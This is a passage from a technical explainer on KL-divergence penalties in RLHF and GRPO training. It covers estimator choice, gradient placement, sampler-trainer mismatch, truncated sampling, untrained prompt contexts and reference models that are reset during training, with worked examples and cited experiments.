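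The two optima can be far apart. Suppose a prompt has two possible outputs, and the reference model gives one of them a probability of 10⁻⁶. This rare output earns a reward of 1, the common one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Under the intended objective, the reward multiplies the rare output's odds by exp(1/0.1), about 22,000, so the best policy produces it about 2.2% of the time.

With the reference-to-policy KL, the best policy is the one at which a slightly higher probability p for the rare output gains as much reward as it costs in penalty:

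1 = 0.1 · [(1 − 10⁻⁶)/(1 − p) − 10⁻⁶/p]

The last term is negligible at the solution, so 1 − p is about 0.1 and the best policy produces the rare output about 90% of the time. The policy-to-reference KL is 12.1 nats, compared with 0.19 nats at the intended optimum, even though β is 0.1 in both cases.

The gap widens as the output becomes rarer under the reference. If its reference probability is 10⁻⁹, its probability falls to about 0.002% at the intended optimum but stays at about 90% at the optimum for the reference-to-policy KL. That KL weights each output by its probability under the reference, so an output that the reference almost never produces contributes almost nothing to it.

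The comparison also depends on β:

| β | Rare output at the intended optimum | Rare output at the reference-to-policy optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.003% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 95% |

At a β of 0.05, however, k3 in the loss preserves about 5% of the old behaviour, while the intended penalty preserves only 0.2%, because the reference-to-policy KL becomes very large as the common output disappears. k3 in the loss is therefore not always weaker than the intended penalty. But it mainly preserves outputs that the reference produced often and does little to prevent those it almost never produced, so it is a poor fit if the aim is to prevent new kinds of harmful output.

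Training may not reach these optima. If a policy produces an output only once in a million responses, it may never sample that output during training, and so never earn the reward for it. The gap between the KL penalty's number and how much it constrains the model matters most when training on other prompts, or on intermediate steps, has already made the output common enough to reinforce.

### Tokens that lead to later divergence

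The choice of an early token affects the KL at every later position. Suppose the policy and the reference both open with "Sure" half the time and "Sorry" half the time. After "Sorry", their KL is zero, but after "Sure", it totals 5 nats over the rest of the response. The sequence-level KL is 2.5 nats, and the policy could lower it by opening with "Sorry" more often. But the KL at the first token is zero because both models give it the same probabilities, so a penalty computed separately at each token provides no gradient toward that change.

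The full gradient multiplies ∇log π at each position t by the sum of the log ratios from t to the end of the response. Token-level losses keep only the log ratio at t, which Tang and Munos say gives a partial gradient at best, even when the estimator has the right gradient for a single token. Putting k1 in the reward avoids this problem if the algorithm counts all later penalties against each token, for example by subtracting the response's total KL from its reward.

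When k3 is applied per token in the loss, its gradient is not that of any standard sequence-level divergence. At each position the gradient matches that of the reference-to-policy KL, but the preceding text comes from the policy, whereas that KL would average over text from the reference. Shah and colleagues warn that updates that are not the gradient of any single objective may not converge, even near an optimum.

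*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the missing term for GRPO and adds it back. Its method, FRPO, first uses the reward alone to compute each response's advantage, the score that determines how strongly to reinforce it. At each token, it then subtracts β times the sum of the current and later log ratios. This needs no further passes through the model.

They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 mathematics problems and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 63.9% with FRPO and 51.3% with the usual KL in the loss. The 4-billion-parameter model did worse with FRPO, scoring 41.1% compared with 46.5% for the usual loss. Restoring the later terms brings the penalty closer to the stated one but does not reliably raise scores.

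### Group normalisation can change the effective coefficient

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and in its original form divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the reward includes the KL penalty, this division rescales the penalty too.

When every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in their KL penalties, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels β. Apart from the effect of any small constant in the denominator, a β of 0.001 then produces the same update as a β of 1, so the penalty is stronger than a small β suggests. The update depends only on which responses diverged most from the reference.

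Yao and colleagues found that training collapsed for all three models when the KL was put in the reward before this normalisation, but ran normally when the KL was in the loss. This is compatible with Shah and colleagues' finding that k1 in the reward was stable in their on-policy runs, because they used a different baseline, which subtracts the mean reward of the other responses to the prompt and does not divide by a standard deviation.

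KL in the loss avoids this rescaling, but its strength relative to the reward still varies between prompts. For right-or-wrong rewards, Yao and colleagues show that dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the reward's gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers the policy gets right, but does not change the KL term. Relative to the raw reward, the effective KL coefficient is therefore β · √(p(1 − p)), which is half of β when the policy is right half the time and about a tenth of β when it is right 1% of the time. The penalty is relatively weakest on prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves. *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which removes this effect.

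### When the wrong gradient makes a visible difference

Tang and Munos first tested the gradients on the 100-option problem they had used to compare estimators, where they could compute the exact answer. When they trained the policy only to reduce the KL, the KL rose with k1 in the loss, probably because the updates averaged zero and moved the policy at random. With k3 in the loss, the KL fell, but more slowly than with the intended gradient. When they added a reward, the policy trained with k3 in the loss approached the reference-to-policy optimum instead of the intended one.

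They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, rewarding it for matching the correct answer, and plotted the reward against the policy-to-reference KL. k1 in the loss needed the most KL to reach a given reward, as expected of a penalty with no effect. But k3 in the loss and the intended token-level gradient gave similar curves. The plot used a β of 0.001, and they report the same pattern at other values.

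This is the best evidence that putting k3 in the loss can be harmless even though its gradient differs from the intended one. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for the two directions of KL to be almost equal, and the first row of the coefficient table above supports that explanation. They expect the difference to matter more in long runs that move the policy further, but they did not test this. Similar reward–KL curves also do not rule out a difference on rare outputs, because a few tokens with very large probability ratios can contribute little to an average KL.

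In their second language-model experiment, the policy started far from the reference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with no reward. The intended token-level gradient steadily lowered the KL, while using k3 in the loss lowered it only a little. A sequence-level gradient, which includes the effect of each token on later ones, lowered the KL faster than any token-level loss, and reducing its noise sped this up further. This experiment was distillation, not RLHF, but it shows that the choice of gradient can determine whether the policy approaches the reference at all.

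### Stable training does not mean the intended constraint

Shah and colleagues compared k1 and k3 in on-policy training, with each placed either in the loss or in the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics at β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, sampling five responses per prompt.

k1 in the loss made Llama unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, and the paper's text and figure caption disagree about the values in between. In the stable runs, the model scored about as well as one trained with no KL penalty, as the zero average gradient predicts. Shah and colleagues suggest that the noise from the useless term caused the instability.

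k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse for both models at every β. They attribute this to high bias and variance. The feedback in the refusal example is one way it could happen, because a token that has become rare receives a large penalty when it appears and so becomes rarer.

k3 in the loss and k1 in the reward both trained stably, but k1 in the reward gave better models. The table shows its average relative improvement over k3 in the loss. The in-domain tests were two sets of mathematics problems, and the out-of-domain tests were college physics, chemistry and biology questions.

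| Model | In-domain gain | Out-of-domain gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (β = 0.05) | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

A separate experiment supports the gradient explanation. Adding the same estimator to both the reward and the loss supplies both parts of the gradient, so even k3 should work as intended. Shah and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B for 150 steps with a β of 0.1. All three configurations with the correct gradient (k1 in the reward, k1 in both places and k3 in both places) beat k3 in the loss only. Of the three, k1 in the reward did best on mathematics and k3 in both places did best out of domain.

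But higher scores do not show that the penalty kept the policy closer to the reference. In the main experiments, raising β lowered performance. In another test, on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, the model trained with no KL penalty did best. Checkpoints of the Qwen model gave more direct evidence. The reference-to-policy KL stayed lower with k3 in the loss, while the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, stayed lower with k1 in the reward. This fits the derivation, since k3 in the loss penalises the policy for rarely producing outputs that the reference often produced. Shah and colleagues say that these measurements do not explain the difference in scores.

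Training can therefore be stable without enforcing the stated KL. Training with k1 in the loss was sometimes smooth with no constraint, and training with k3 in the loss was smooth with a constraint in the other direction. k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss were also the two stable placements when Shah and colleagues trained on responses from older copies of the policy.

### Repairing the gradient

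Training often samples a large batch of responses and then makes several updates on it, so the policy that generated a response, π_old, may differ from the current policy, π. An importance weight, w = π/π_old, corrects for this by giving more weight to tokens that π is more likely to produce than π_old. Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO applies this weight to the reward term but omits it from the KL term. They correct this by multiplying k3 by w in the loss.

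The weight also repairs the gradient. Because w depends on the current weights, differentiating the product gives two pieces:

∇(w · k3) = w · [k3 + (1 − r)] · ∇log π = w · log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π

The r terms cancel and leave the intended coefficient, which on-policy is again 13.1 for the token that rose from one in a million to one half. The repair works even when π and π_old are identical, because w still has a gradient when its value is 1. If the code treats w as a constant, the repair fails and the update again follows the reference-to-policy KL.

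*DeepSeek-V3.2* adopts the same formula and reports that the unbiased gradient helps training converge stably. It also reports that some domains, such as mathematics, can benefit from a weak KL penalty or none. With a correct gradient, training applies the KL penalty with the weight β given in the objective, but a developer can still set β close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues report large gains from their corrected methods. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, their best result on AIME 2025 was 52.1%, compared with 40.6% for GRPO. However, the runs also differed in how they clipped the importance weights and filtered prompts, and the corrected methods periodically updated the model that the KL was measured against. We therefore cannot attribute the gain to the KL correction alone.

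For on-policy training, putting k2 in the loss is simpler. A developer who wants to keep k3 in the log can combine the two:

loss term = k2 + stop(k3 − k2)

Here "stop" makes automatic differentiation treat the bracketed expression as a constant. The term has the value of k3 but the gradient of k2.

All of these token-level fixes still omit a token's effect on later KL. Yao and colleagues make this point about importance weighting, which corrects for which policy generated the tokens but does not add the missing terms. Including those terms requires a sequence-level gradient, KL in the reward without dividing by the standard deviation, or a correction like FRPO's. The sequence-level gradient can be noisy for long responses, particularly off-policy, where the exact importance weight is a product over every token.

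### Checking a training library

The problem has appeared in widely used code. In June 2025, Tang and Munos named two open-source RLHF projects, TRL and Open Instruct, as likely to be affected, along with the published pseudocode for GRPO. Shah and colleagues list settings for three other libraries that put k1 in the reward. In verl, the user turns on KL in the reward and sets the penalty type to "kl". In OpenRLHF, the user selects k1 and leaves the KL loss option unset. In SkyRL, the user selects k1 and turns on KL in the reward. These settings are recommendations, and a run with the defaults may behave differently. A fourth library, Prime-RL, appears to have removed its KL loss term.

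Defaults change between versions, so the code in use is a better guide than a library's name. A developer can test a KL term in the loss on one sampled token with a policy probability of 0.5 and a reference probability of 0.000001. With β set to 1, the term's derivative with respect to the token's log probability should be 13.1. A value close to 1 means that the code is using k1 or k3 without a working importance weight. A second token, with a policy probability of 0.25 and a reference probability of 0.5, shows which one it is using. The derivative should be −0.69, but k1 gives 1 and k3 gives −1.

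Another test checks whether the penalty accounts for the first token's effect on the KL at later tokens. The developer lowers the reference's probability for the last token of a response and recomputes the total coefficient on the first token, including any KL in the reward. If the coefficient does not change, the penalty ignores that effect.

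## Which samples and prompts the KL is measured on

The policy-to-reference KL is an average over the policy's own responses, but in most training systems a separate copy of the model generates the responses, and its probabilities differ from those of the policy being trained. The prompts come from a training set that may not resemble what people send after release. A developer can therefore compute the average correctly and still learn little about the KL on the policy's own responses to users' prompts.

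### Why the sampler and the trainer disagree

RL systems usually write responses with an inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with a separate training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron. The inference engine's copy of the model is the sampler, and the training engine's copy is the trainer. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the sampler and trainer give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights, because the engines differ in their low-level routines, the order in which they add numbers, and their numerical precision.

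*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the log probabilities that the training and inference engines computed with the same Qwen3-8B weights, along a response to a competition mathematics problem. The log probabilities clearly differed, and in some cases the most likely token did too.

Small numerical differences can change the text a lot. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) ran the same models twice with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so the two runs should have matched. At most one response in 100 was identical. The median response diverged after roughly 400 to 500 characters, which they consider typical of rounding that varies with how the engine batches requests. One changed token alters everything after it, so this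 result does not imply that the underlying probabilities were far apart.

The sampler's weights may also be out of date. In asynchronous training, workers keep generating with the last checkpoint they received while the trainer keeps updating the model. Zhang calls the resulting gap a permanent feature of such systems. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the lag in the weights, which grows with the updates, from the numerical discrepancy, which stays roughly fixed. More consistent numerical routines reduce the discrepancy but not the lag.

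Compressing the sampler's stored record of earlier tokens saves memory but widens the gap further. *Sparse-RL* (2026) splits the mismatch into one factor for old weights and another for the compression. In tasks with many turns, the sampler and the trainer may also receive different inputs. According to *RTPO* (2026), systems often generate a turn from a shortened or summarised history and then recompute its probabilities from the full one. The mismatch grows in later turns, as more history is omitted.

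### What the average measures instead

Let μ be the distribution that produced the samples. The log ratio that k1 averages splits into two parts:

log(π/π_ref) = log(μ/π_ref) − log(μ/π)

Averaging over samples from μ turns each part into a KL divergence:

E_μ[log(π/π_ref)] = KL(μ‖π_ref) − KL(μ‖π)

The average of log(π/π_ref) over samples from μ is KL(μ‖π_ref) − KL(μ‖π). This equals KL(π‖π_ref) when μ and π are the same, but not in general. Because KL(μ‖π) is never negative, the average is at most KL(μ‖π_ref), the sampler's KL from the reference.

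In the yes-or-no example, suppose training has raised "yes" from 50% to 70%, but the samples come from an older checkpoint that answered "yes" 60% of the time. The policy's true KL is 0.082 nats. On the old samples, k1 averages −0.002, close to the zero expected from an unchanged policy, while k3 averages 0.093, which is too high. PyTorch's documentation for its k3 function warns that on tokens from any source other than the current policy, the result is still non-negative but no longer estimates the KL in either direction.

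The extreme case is a dataset that the reference model wrote before training began. Then μ is π_ref, the first term vanishes, and the average of k1 is −KL(π_ref‖π). Such data can still support a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π), since estimating that KL requires samples from the reference. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) trains on responses of this kind and uses that penalty.

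Multiplying the estimate for a single token by the importance weight π/μ corrects it when the samples come from μ instead of π. Zhang and Ba show that this weight keeps any unbiased estimator unbiased. In the example, weighted k1 averages 0.082, the true value.

Long responses are harder to correct. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out that a token's weight adjusts its probability given the text before it, but that text still came from the sampler. Correcting for the earlier text too means multiplying the weights of all the tokens. If each weight were 1.01, the product over a thousand tokens would be about 21,000, so a few responses could dominate the average. Shah and colleagues report that developers instead use token-level weights when the KL is in the reward. Summing over the whole vocabulary at each position removes the error from the sampled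 token but not from the preceding text.

The source of the samples affects the gradient too. On the policy's own samples, k1 in the loss has a gradient that averages zero. On the sampler's, the average is

E_μ[∇log π] = −∇KL(μ‖π)

Minimising the loss therefore increases KL(μ‖π), which pushes the policy away from the copy of the model that generated its training data. Using k2 in the loss gives the right token-level gradient on-policy, but this gradient also becomes biased on old samples. Yao and colleagues say the bias is generally smaller than with k1 or k3.

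### Tokens that truncated sampling never draws

Developers often change how the sampler picks tokens. Temperature divides the logits, so a value below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Both set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep.

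If the trainer scores top-p samples with the policy's full distribution, the logged KL leaves out any change among the tokens that top-p discards. Suppose the reference gives one token a probability of almost 1 and another a probability of one in a million, and after training the policy gives them 0.96 and 0.04. With top-p at 0.95, the first token alone passes the threshold, so the sampler never draws the second.

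| Calculation | KL in nats |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.385 |
| k1 on truncated samples | −0.041 |
| k1 on truncated samples, with importance weight | −0.039 |
| k3 on truncated samples | 0.0008 |

The token has become 40,000 times as likely, yet k3 is about 1/450 of the true KL. More samples would not help, because every sample is the same token.

Importance weights don't help either, because they require a sampler that can produce everything the policy can, and truncation rules out some tokens. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that under top-k sampling, if nothing else differs between the engines, the weight on each kept token equals the total probability of the kept tokens. The same holds for top-p, and in the example the weight is 0.96. Multiplying by this weight shrinks the terms that are present but doesn't restore the missing one.

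This omission is harmless if the released model always uses the same truncation, since it would then never produce the second token at that position. But anyone running an open-weight model can turn truncation off, and the token would then appear 4% of the time. Further training could also raise the token's probability above the cutoff.

*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveyed 19 trainers, three inference engines, and 123 technical reports and public recipes. Of the 55 entries that disclosed their training sampler, seven (13%) had a mismatch and no correction. The remaining entries did not disclose their settings, so the true share could be higher or lower. Several frameworks added corrections only during 2026.

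The same paper cites three 300-step runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by contributors to Hugging Face's TRL library. Entropy over the last 20 steps was 3.63 with top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 512, 0.69 without top-p truncation, and 0.54 when the trainer rescaled its probabilities over the tokens the sampler had kept. The run that reached 3.63 already used importance ratios. These figures are entropies rather than KLs, and each comes from a single run, but they suggest that a policy can shift a lot of probability towards tokens missing from its training samples.

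*Stale but Stable* (2026) describes two remedies. The trainer can apply the sampler's cutoff to its own probabilities, so that both use the same set of tokens. The logged KL then measures only the truncated policy and still does not limit the probabilities of the tokens cut off. Alternatively, the developer can turn truncation off during training, as in the paper's experiments, where the KL between trainer and sampler was on the order of 0.001. If this is a mean per token, it comes to about 1 nat over a thousand-token response, which is small only relative to a large policy-to-reference KL.

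Sampling temperature can instead make the logged KL too high. In the yes-or-no example where the policy gives "yes" a probability of 60%, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises "yes" to 64% of the samples. k1 then averages 0.037 nats, although the true KL at a temperature of 1 is 0.020. Latif and colleagues sampled with a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.95 during training but scored the tokens with unaltered logits. They say their logged figure is therefore not an unbiased estimate of the KL.

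### Asynchronous training with a small penalty

A biased KL penalty can still be useful. Shah and colleagues tested the k1 and k3 estimators, each in the reward and in the loss, in highly asynchronous training, where none of the four combinations gives an unbiased gradient of the sequence-level KL. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, which set how far the sampler may lag behind the trainer. Each run used a β of 0.005, 16 responses per prompt and up to 350 training steps.

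Training was unstable without a KL penalty, but stable with the k1 estimator in the reward or the k3 estimator in the loss. It was also unstable with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward, as it had been in on-policy training. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern when trained on competition mathematics at an asynchrony level of 10, and k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss on every evaluation task.

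Even a small β with a biased gradient can keep asynchronous training from breaking down. This may be because both working placements still pull the policy towards a fixed model, which limits how far it can move from the older policy that generated its samples. k1 in the loss provides no such pull, and it also pushes the policy away from that older policy.

These results, however, concern stability and test scores, and a run can score well while its logged KL understates how far the policy has moved. In the asynchronous runs, Shah and colleagues tracked performance on held-out problems but did not compare the logged KL with the true KL.

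### Prompts and contexts outside training

Even if responses are sampled perfectly, the measured KL depends on which prompts are used. A language model defines a separate distribution over responses for every prompt, and the prompt includes the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool outputs and earlier turns. Two models can therefore have identical response distributions on every training prompt but give opposite answers to the same request under a system prompt that wasn't used in training.

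Researchers sometimes accept this kind of gap for practical reasons. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), a paper on imitation learning for control tasks, derives a bound that requires a small KL in every state. Constraining every state is impractical, so the paper uses the average KL over its dataset instead.

Latif and colleagues apply the argument to a change of system prompt. They trained VibeThinker-3B, a small model tuned for reasoning, to refuse harmful requests more often. During training, they used a guardrail, a system prompt instructing the model to decide whether a request was safe and to refuse if it wasn't. They tested the model without the guardrail because people who run an open model may not include one.

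By Pinsker's inequality, the average KL over a set of prompts limits how much the unsafe rate on those prompts can change. This limit applies only in the context where the KL was measured, which here means requests with the guardrail attached. The training penalty doesn't measure KL in plain chat, so it gives no limit on the unsafe rate there.

### The logged KL beside the unsafe rates

Among other methods, Latif and colleagues tested GRPO with k3 in the loss and a β of 0.04. They trained on 800 harmful requests and 200 benign instructions. The logged k3 average stayed below about 0.0019 per token.

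The judge labels whole responses, which averaged roughly 750 to 790 tokens, so a KL of 0.0019 nats per token could add up to about 1.5 nats per response. At 1.5 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows the unsafe rate to change by up to 87 percentage points, compared with about 3 points at 0.0019 nats. The bound therefore barely limited the unsafe rate even with the guardrail in place, before allowing for the altered temperature and top-p.

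They also trained the model with evolution strategies, which score randomly altered copies of the weights and move towards the better ones. ESPG, their proposed method, adds an anchor that pulls the weights back towards their starting values. Neither version uses a KL penalty. The safety test used eight responses to each of 200 harmful prompts, all in plain chat.

| Model | Unsafe responses | Change in points (95% interval) | Mathematics problems solved, of 200 |
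|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.44% | – | 186 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 15.25% | −0.19 (−1.9 to +1.6) | 176 |
| Evolution strategies, no anchor | 13.75% | −1.69 (−3.9 to +0.4) | 183 |
| ESPG | 9.94% | −5.50 (−7.6 to −3.5) | 185 |

The GRPO run's logged KL was small, and its unsafe rate in plain chat did not detectably change, so the run is not an example of a small KL hiding harm. The study shows only that the logged KL could not have guaranteed this result.

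The mathematics scores are weak evidence of a change outside the training prompts. The GRPO model left 49 of the 200 problems without a final answer, compared with 23 to 26 for the other three models. It solved ten fewer problems than the starting model, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

Each method had only one training run, and the researchers had already checked earlier runs on the same 200 safety prompts. The same language model supplied both the training reward and the test labels. GRPO also had a different training set and budget from the other two methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the KL penalty.

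### Weight changes that cost little KL

A penalty on training prompts limits some changes to the weights much more than others. For a small weight change u, Latif and colleagues approximate the average KL on the training prompts as

KL ≈ ½ · uᵀFu

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's log probabilities are to each direction of change. Written out, uᵀFu is the average of (u · ∇log π)² over training prompts and the responses the starting model gives to them. So the KL cost is half the average squared change in the log probability of those responses. A weight change that barely affects them costs almost nothing, whatever it does elsewhere.

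If a direction has no effect on training responses, the reward provides no gradient along it either, so plain gradient descent would not move the model in that direction. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient for each weight separately, can still do so. A more likely problem is a direction that affects training responses slightly, but enough for the reward to provide a gradient, and affects other responses much more.

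Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time, with or without a guardrail. A weight change then lowers the log-odds of refusal by 0.2 when the guardrail is present and by 2 when it is absent.

| Context | Refusals before | Refusals after | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| With guardrail (training) | 90% | 88% | 0.002 |
| Plain chat | 90% | 55% | 0.41 |

The shift in log-odds is ten times as large in plain chat, but the KL is about 200 times as large. For small changes, the KL grows with the square of the shift. A guardrail could plausibly have this effect, because an explicit instruction to refuse may keep the model refusing even after its own tendency to refuse has weakened. Raising β would penalize the change in proportion to its KL in training, so β times 0.002 nats would have to outweigh any reward gained from the change.

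The anchor in ESPG penalises the distance between the new and old weights equally in every direction, which amounts to replacing F with the identity matrix. The penalty therefore doesn't depend on the training prompts. In the test results, the unsafe rate was 3.8 points lower with the anchor than without it, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.1 points.

That comparison supports the anchor in this one setting, but a short distance in weight space doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour either, because the model may be very sensitive to changes in the direction the weights moved. Latif and colleagues derive a bound on the unsafe rate that depends on this sensitivity, which they did not estimate. They also note that such a bound limits improvement as much as deterioration.

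### Whether restraint carries over to new prompts

Mathematically, a small KL on one set of prompts doesn't limit the KL on others, but a real model uses the same weights to answer all of them. It can't freely change its behaviour on some prompts while preserving it on thousands of varied training prompts that are similar. In terms of the Fisher matrix, the directions that matter for training responses probably overlap with those that matter for many other responses, so the penalty also restrains changes to those responses. The overlap should be greatest when the training prompts are varied and resemble the prompts the model receives in use.

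ESPG provides indirect support. It trained only with the guardrail present, on 30 prompts, yet the unsafe rate was lower in plain chat on requests outside that set. This shows that behaviour learned in one context can carry over to another. However, it is evidence that a change can carry over, not that restraint on change can, and the same shared weights could also spread an unwanted change.

Shah and colleagues' checkpoint measurements are more direct evidence. In these measurements, k3 in the loss kept the reference-to-policy KL lower than k1 in the reward did. Shah and colleagues measured the KL on held-out problems from the mathematics dataset used for training and on biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The k3 term in the loss therefore seems to have restrained the model even on questions in a subject that the model did not train on.

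The evidence is narrow. Both sets consist of exam-style questions with checkable answers, and the comparison is between two penalties rather than a penalty and no penalty. The evidence also concerns the direction of KL that gives little weight to outputs the reference model almost never produces.

A developer can measure the missing KL for a particular model by sampling responses from the trained policy at a temperature of 1, without truncation, on prompts like those the model receives in use. Both the policy and the reference then score these responses in the same engine. This measurement requires no gradients or reward model. For VibeThinker-3B, the relevant prompts would be harmful requests in plain chat.

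## Reference models that are replaced during training

In the standard set-up, the reference is a frozen copy of the starting model, so the KL measures how far the policy has moved since training began. Several recent methods replace the reference during training. The logged KL then measures how far the policy has moved from a later model, and it can stay small while the policy keeps moving away from the starting model.

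### Four kinds of moving reference

A hard reset copies the current policy's weights into the reference, so the measured KL drops to zero and starts to rise again. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, reset the reference by hand during a long training run at NVIDIA, mainly when validation scores fell or stopped improving. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, reset it whenever the KL loss passed 0.2 while training Qwen3 base models to reason in languages such as Thai and Korean instead of English.

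When the KL was high, Ziegler and colleagues' controller raised β, which pulls the policy back toward the reference model. The reset rule instead replaces the reference model with the current policy, so the logged KL never stays above 0.2 for long, however far the policy has moved from the original model. If the 0.2 is a mean per token, as is usual for GRPO's KL loss, each reset can remove about 200 nats per thousand-token response from the logged KL.

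A moving average changes the reference gradually. After each update, or every few updates, the training code sets the reference weights to η times their old value plus (1 − η) times the policy's current weights. Zhang and Ba got their best results on question answering with η at 0.99 and a refresh every 10 steps. With these settings, the starting weights still make up 61% of the average after 500 steps, but less than 1% after 5,000.

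Other developers train in stages and use the model from each stage as the reference for the next. *RefineFly* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that steers drones from camera images and written instructions. The first stage samples training scenes in their natural proportions and uses the original model as the reference. The second samples every scene equally often and uses the policy from the end of the first stage. The same thing happens without any special method when a developer starts a new round of RLHF from the last released model and uses it as the reference.

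The reference can also be the rollout policy, the version of the model that generated the current batch. *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) scores a group of responses and computes the distribution over them that best trades standardised reward against KL from the rollout policy. It then fits the policy to this distribution and samples the next batch from the updated policy. When a small model was rewarded only for reversing a whole 10-token sequence correctly, its error rate was 7.4% with the anchor to the rollout policy and above 99% without it. But because the reference is replaced with each new batch, the anchor limits only how far the policy moves in one round of updates.

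| Reference | What the logged KL measures |
|---|---|
| Frozen starting model | All change since training began |
| Hard reset | Change since the last reset |
| Moving average | Recent change, over a window that η sets |
| End of the previous stage | Change within the current stage |
| Rollout policy | Change since the model generated the current batch |

### What repeated resets do to the coefficient

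Assume that each stage trains until it reaches its optimum, that the reward and β stay the same, and that the reference then resets to the result. The first stage multiplies the reference's probabilities by exp(r/β), apart from a normalising constant:

π_1 ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β)

The second stage does the same to π_1:

π_2 ∝ π_1 · exp(r/β) ∝ π_ref · exp(2r/β)

After n stages the policy is

π_n ∝ π_ref · exp(n·r/β)

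which is exactly the optimum of a single stage with the coefficient β/n. Five stages at a β of 0.1 end where one stage at 0.02 would have ended, although the configuration file says 0.1 throughout. With more resets the effective coefficient approaches zero. If the reward or the coefficient differs between stages, the exponents still add up, and stage k contributes r_k/β_k.

Little of this appears in the log, as the earlier example of a rare output shows. The output starts with a probability of one in a million and earns one unit more reward than the alternative, and β is 0.1.

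| Stage | Probability of the rare output | KL to the stage's reference | KL to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 3.8 | 13.8 |
| 3 | Over 99.9999% | 0.002 | 13.8 |

After a single reset, training raises the output's probability from 2.2% to 99.8%. By the third stage the policy has almost nothing left to gain, so the logged KL is only 0.002 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, no event's probability changed by more than about 3 percentage points during that stage, but the output's probability has risen from one in a million to near certainty since training began.

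Resets also weaken the penalty when k3 is used in the loss. In the same example, that penalty keeps the common output at about 10% after the first stage. Each reset makes the reduced share the new reference point, so the common output falls to 0.9% after the second stage and 0.08% after the third.

Using the rollout policy as the reference amounts to resetting the reference after every batch. Kaddour standardises the rewards within each group. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, this puts a right answer at least 2 units above a wrong one, so an exact fit multiplies the odds of a right answer within the group by at least e², or about 7.4. If ten successive fits on a prompt were all exact and the group always contained both kinds of answer, the odds would grow by a factor of at least 485 million.

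Stages usually stop before they reach the optimum, and a stage that stops early changes the probabilities less. The effective coefficient is therefore β/n only if each stage trains for long enough, and a run with five resets (six stages) may not reach β/6.

### Small steps can add up to a large distance

The logged KLs of the first two stages in the table add up to 4.0 nats, yet the policy is 13.8 nats from the original. This can happen because KL, unlike an ordinary distance, does not obey the triangle inequality, so the direct KL between two models can be larger than the sum of the KLs through a third.

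For the normal distributions in Schulman's test, moving the mean by 1 gives a KL of 0.5 nats, and the KL grows with the square of the distance. After ten such moves in the same direction, with the reference reset after each, the mean is 10 away from where it started. The logged KL is 0.5 nats for each move, or 5 nats in total, but the KL to the original is 10²/2, or 50 nats. In general, the KL to the original after n equal steps in one direction is n² times the KL of a single step.

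The total KL depends on the direction of the steps. In a space with many dimensions, ten steps at right angles to one another would end 5 nats from the start, while a second step that reverses the first would bring the KL back to zero. The total can therefore be larger or smaller than the sum of the logged KLs.

Stages that share a reward are probably closer to the 50-nat case. Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(s·x) moves its mean by s. If the reward rises steadily in one direction, each stage's optimum moves the policy the same distance that way, so ten stages at β again match one stage at β/10.

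Limits on the change in an event's probability do combine across stages, because the total change is at most the sum of the changes at each stage. If the KLs of the stages are K_1 to K_n, Pinsker's inequality limits the total change to the sum of the √(K_i/2). For ten stages at 0.02 nats each, the limit is 10 percentage points per stage and 100 in total, which rules out nothing. To keep the total within 10 points, each stage would have to stay within 1 point, which requires a KL of 0.0002 nats, a hundredth of what a single stage would need for the same guarantee.

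### A moving average slows the policy without stopping it

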